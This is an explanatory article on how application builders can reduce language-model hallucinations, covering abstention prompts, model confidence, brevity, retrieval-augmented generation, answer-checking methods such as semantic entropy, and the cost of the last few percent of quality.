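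A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. With c set to 1, however, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the gap, because both are reasoning models. The o4-mini model hardly ever declined to answer, although OpenAI's earlier page *Introducing SimpleQA* had reported that two other reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined more often than non-reasoning models.

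Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates don't show how often a leading model errs in late 2026. They lend some support to Huyen's remark that year that models are getting much better at admitting ignorance. Even so, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted.

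## Which of her remedies work in an application?

A builder who can't train the model can still write the prompt, choose which documents go into it, and check an answer before a user sees it. In August 2023 Huyen listed "ad-hoc tips" of this kind: add more context to the prompt, have the model reason step by step, compare several of its answers, and ask it to be concise. Three months earlier she also mentioned prompts that tell a model to admit when it is unsure.

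### Can a model tell what it knows?

A prompt that lets a model say "I don't know" can work only if Schulman was right that models know whether they know something, which Huyen called "a big claim". If he was wrong, the model would give that answer to the wrong questions.

The 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues, had already mostly supported Schulman's view. But a model's probabilities could reveal its uncertainty to researchers without affecting whether it answers.

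Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by giving four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the answer it chose, then asked the questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. Models were more likely to abstain on questions they had first answered with lower confidence. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect as the other factors they tested, such as the question's topic.

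To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, they used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured the difference in its internal activity between 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answered other questions made it abstain less often, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more often.

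This is good evidence that models have an internal signal of confidence and act on it, but the signal can be wrong, and a model that is confident of a false answer will still give it. Models also differ in how readily they abstain. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, they asked again and required an answer, to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong one. When they told GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. Abstaining at random would have withheld about equal shares of both, so the model could distinguish its right answers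 from its wrong ones, but only roughly.

The same instruction had very different effects on other models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44.4% to 32.5%. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions, which would make it useless in a product.

The researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, asks the model how confident it is and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. It also announces a score: 1 point for a right answer, minus 1 for a wrong one, and 0.4 for abstaining. A model with a probability p of being right should then answer only if

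p − (1 − p) > 0.4

which means that p must exceed 0.7. GPT-5 mini's results, as shares of all the questions, were:

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| I-CALM | 36% | 20% | 44% |

The best prompt again depends on c, the points lost for a wrong answer when a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. The question alone works best when c is below about 0.3, I-CALM from there to about 1, and simple permission to abstain above that. A quiz app and a pharmacy's chatbot should therefore use different prompts.

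The announced score doesn't control the model as precisely as the formula suggests. Using a prompt without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong, as before. When they offered 40 points for abstaining, it should never have answered, yet it still gave 68% of its right answers.

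A builder therefore has to test the wording on the model the product will use. It may be simpler to ask for a confidence score with every answer and hide those with low scores. This method did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini but worse for the other two models.

### Short answers

Huyen's argument for short answers is that a model with fewer tokens to generate has fewer chances to make something up. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

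1 − 0.95^n

This is 40% for ten claims and 64% for twenty.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that individual claims also become less reliable in longer responses. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, then looked up every claim in Wikipedia and, if necessary, on Google. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were unsupported, nearly twice the rate in the 100-word version.

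They think the model first uses the facts it is surest of and then has to use ones it is less sure of. Accuracy fell less when the model divided a long text among several topics. Snowballing seemed to matter little, because the rest of a biography was just as accurate when the researchers put errors such as a wrong birth date into its first sentence. By contrast, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that hallucinations do snowball, and faster in bigger models. Part of the first study's decline in accuracy may also come from how it was measured, because a true claim counted as an error if neither lookup supported it, and long biographies probably contain more obscure claims.

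For some questions, asking for a short answer makes hallucination more likely. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) put 876 questions drawn from satirical news to 17 models as part of *Phare*, a set of tests from the company Giskard. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections, though no such plan existed. When told to be brief, 11 of the models became significantly worse at resisting this sort of misinformation, by up to 20%. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's article on the results, Dora (2025) suggests that this is because an effective rebuttal usually takes more words.

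Both findings can hold because the tasks differ. A model writing a biography can choose which facts to include, so a short biography can consist of the facts it is most likely to get right. The question about elite units doesn't allow that choice. The obvious short answer is the name of a country, and any country is wrong. The two effects can occur in the same model, since GPT-4o was one of the 11 models.

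These were all non-reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported that reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that a user stated openly, but no better when the question merely assumed something false. Asking for brevity can also make answers less complete. In *BenchOverflow* (2026), a reminder to be concise lowered the share of fully correct answers, mostly because models left out supporting detail.

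Huyen's advice to ask for short answers is therefore sound for open-ended requests but risky for questions that may contain a mistake. A builder could ask for short answers but allow a longer one when the question needs correcting, though neither Zhao's group nor Giskard tested such a prompt.

### Giving the model the facts

Adding context is the 2023 tip that Huyen has developed most, and it fits her later emphasis on missing information. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Huyen describes in two phases. Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into chunks, uses a model to compute an embedding for each chunk (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and stores the embeddings in a database. When a user asks whether an insurance policy pays for a certain drug, the system computes an embedding for the question and finds the chunks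 with the most similar embeddings. It adds those chunks to the prompt so that the model can use the relevant part of the policy in its answer.

In the book, Huyen recommends trying keyword search first, because it is hard to outperform and a database of embeddings can cost a fifth to a half as much as the model itself. She also cites Anthropic's advice that a collection of less than about 200,000 tokens, or 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole, without retrieval.

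Her rule for choosing between methods is that "finetuning is for form, and RAG is for facts". Under this rule, a developer would finetune a model whose answers have the wrong tone or format, and use retrieval to supply the right facts when the answers get them wrong.

Huyen cites Ovadia and colleagues, who found that retrieval was better than finetuning alone at giving a model new facts. The experiment by Gekhman and colleagues also supports her, since their model learned new facts slowly and then did worse on old ones. But form and facts aren't entirely separate, because finetuning the same model to say "I don't know", which is a matter of form, greatly reduced its false answers.

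Retrieval does not stop a model from adding things that the documents don't contain. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of hallucination research, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that it can happen when the supplied text is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

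Giskard tested a similar gap more systematically. In Phare's tool tests, a model had to extract the details that a piece of software needed, such as a person's first name, surname and age, from a user's request. The researchers altered some requests by adding information, leaving some out, or requiring a unit conversion. Models did worst when information was missing, because they tended to invent the missing value when they should have held back. These tests didn't involve retrieved documents, but they suggest that a builder should tell the model what to do when the documents don't contain the answer.

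Adding more text to a prompt doesn't always help either. Huyen pointed out in 2023 that models make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt than in the middle. On the SuperDataScience podcast in June 2026, she said her research summaries had kept dwelling on companies' New York offices, which she traced to one example buried in her long prompt. The summaries improved when she removed it.

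A web search can find information that the builder never collected, but Huyen called it "painfully expensive" in the same interview. She had asked AI agents to research questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and each request cost about a dollar and sometimes two. Some requests involved a thousand page visits, but she found that these covered only 20 different pages, because the agent's search queries kept returning the same ones. Krohn, the host, suggested saving the pages for reuse. Huyen replied that a search often returns only the part of a page that matches the query, so a saved part may not help with the next query. Krohn said his own searches cost tens of cents, so her figures may be unusually high.

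### Checking the answer

Schulman proposed asking a model for its sources, which gives the user something to check. But a model can invent a source as easily as a fact. Le Jeune and colleagues reprint one answer to the question about elite units in France. It says that Italy will send them and attributes the story to *Le Monde*. A citation helps only if a person or a program opens it and finds the claim there.

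A program can also look for evidence itself. Zhao and colleagues built one for their biographies that splits an answer into single claims and looks up each one. It agreed with human checkers on 89% of 786 claims, took about 7 minutes per answer, and cost about 7 cents. An earlier method, SAFE, ran more searches for each claim but reached only 84% agreement, took 29 minutes per answer, and cost 49 cents. Seven minutes is too long for a chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a report that isn't needed until the next day.

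Many of the program's flags could also be false alarms, and someone has to review them. The program agreed with people on 89% of claims, but the 11% on which it disagreed is a larger share than the 5.5% to 9.5% of claims it flagged in GPT-4o's biographies.

Checking is easier when the builder already has the right answers. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models with questions about Monperrus's own life, whose answers he could check from memory. He then had other models judge the answers. The best judges scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of known hallucinations they caught with the share of flagged answers that were actually wrong. Few products have such complete records to check against. Huyen also warns that model judges need careful instructions. She told the SuperDataScience podcast that some teams had spent 80% of their development time writing these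 instructions. The best teams she has seen also have human experts read 30 to 1,000 outputs a day.

Other methods, including two on Huyen's 2023 reading list, need no outside information because they compare several answers from the same model. Self-consistency has the model work through a problem several times and takes the most common final answer. SelfCheckGPT compares the statements in one answer with other answers to the same prompt, and treats a statement as suspect if the other answers don't support it.

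The difficulty is that two answers can differ in wording and still agree. "He was born in 1871" and "1871" are the same answer to a question about a painter's birth. Semantic entropy, which researchers at Oxford published in *Nature* in June 2024, deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning. If p_k is the share of answers with meaning k, the entropy is

−Σ_k p_k log p_k

If ten answers all give the same year, their entropy is 0. If they are spread evenly over five years, it is log 5, or about 1.6, which suggests that the model is guessing. According to *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations* in Communications of the ACM, this method found 45 errors among 150 claims in generated biographies. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many errors the method missed and how many correct claims it flagged.

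All three methods treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they fail when the model repeats the same mistake. If a model is equally likely to give any of ten years, five answers will all agree only one time in 10,000. But if it has learned a wrong year from its training text and gives it 95% of the time, five answers will agree on that year 77% of the time. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the Oxford researchers, told Communications of the ACM that semantic entropy doesn't catch errors that a model makes consistently.

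Taking a vote can even lower accuracy. If there are two possible answers, the majority of five answers will be right 68% of the time when the model picks the right one 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time when it does so 40% of the time. Choosing among the answers with a separate check avoids this problem if the check is good. According to Huyen's book, OpenAI found in 2021 that having a second model pick the best of several solutions to math problems helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

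### The last few percent

Most of these remedies take extra time or money, or keep some right answers from users. A startup that makes AI sales assistants told Huyen that getting from 80% to 90% of the quality it wanted took as long as getting from 0 to 80%, partly because extra planning and self-correction made the assistant slower.

The LinkedIn team whose case Huyen retells slowed down even more, gaining 80 percentage points in the first month and then about 4 a month over the next four. These percentages measure how much of its intended experience the team had achieved, not the share of true answers, so they don't show how much of the delay hallucinations caused.
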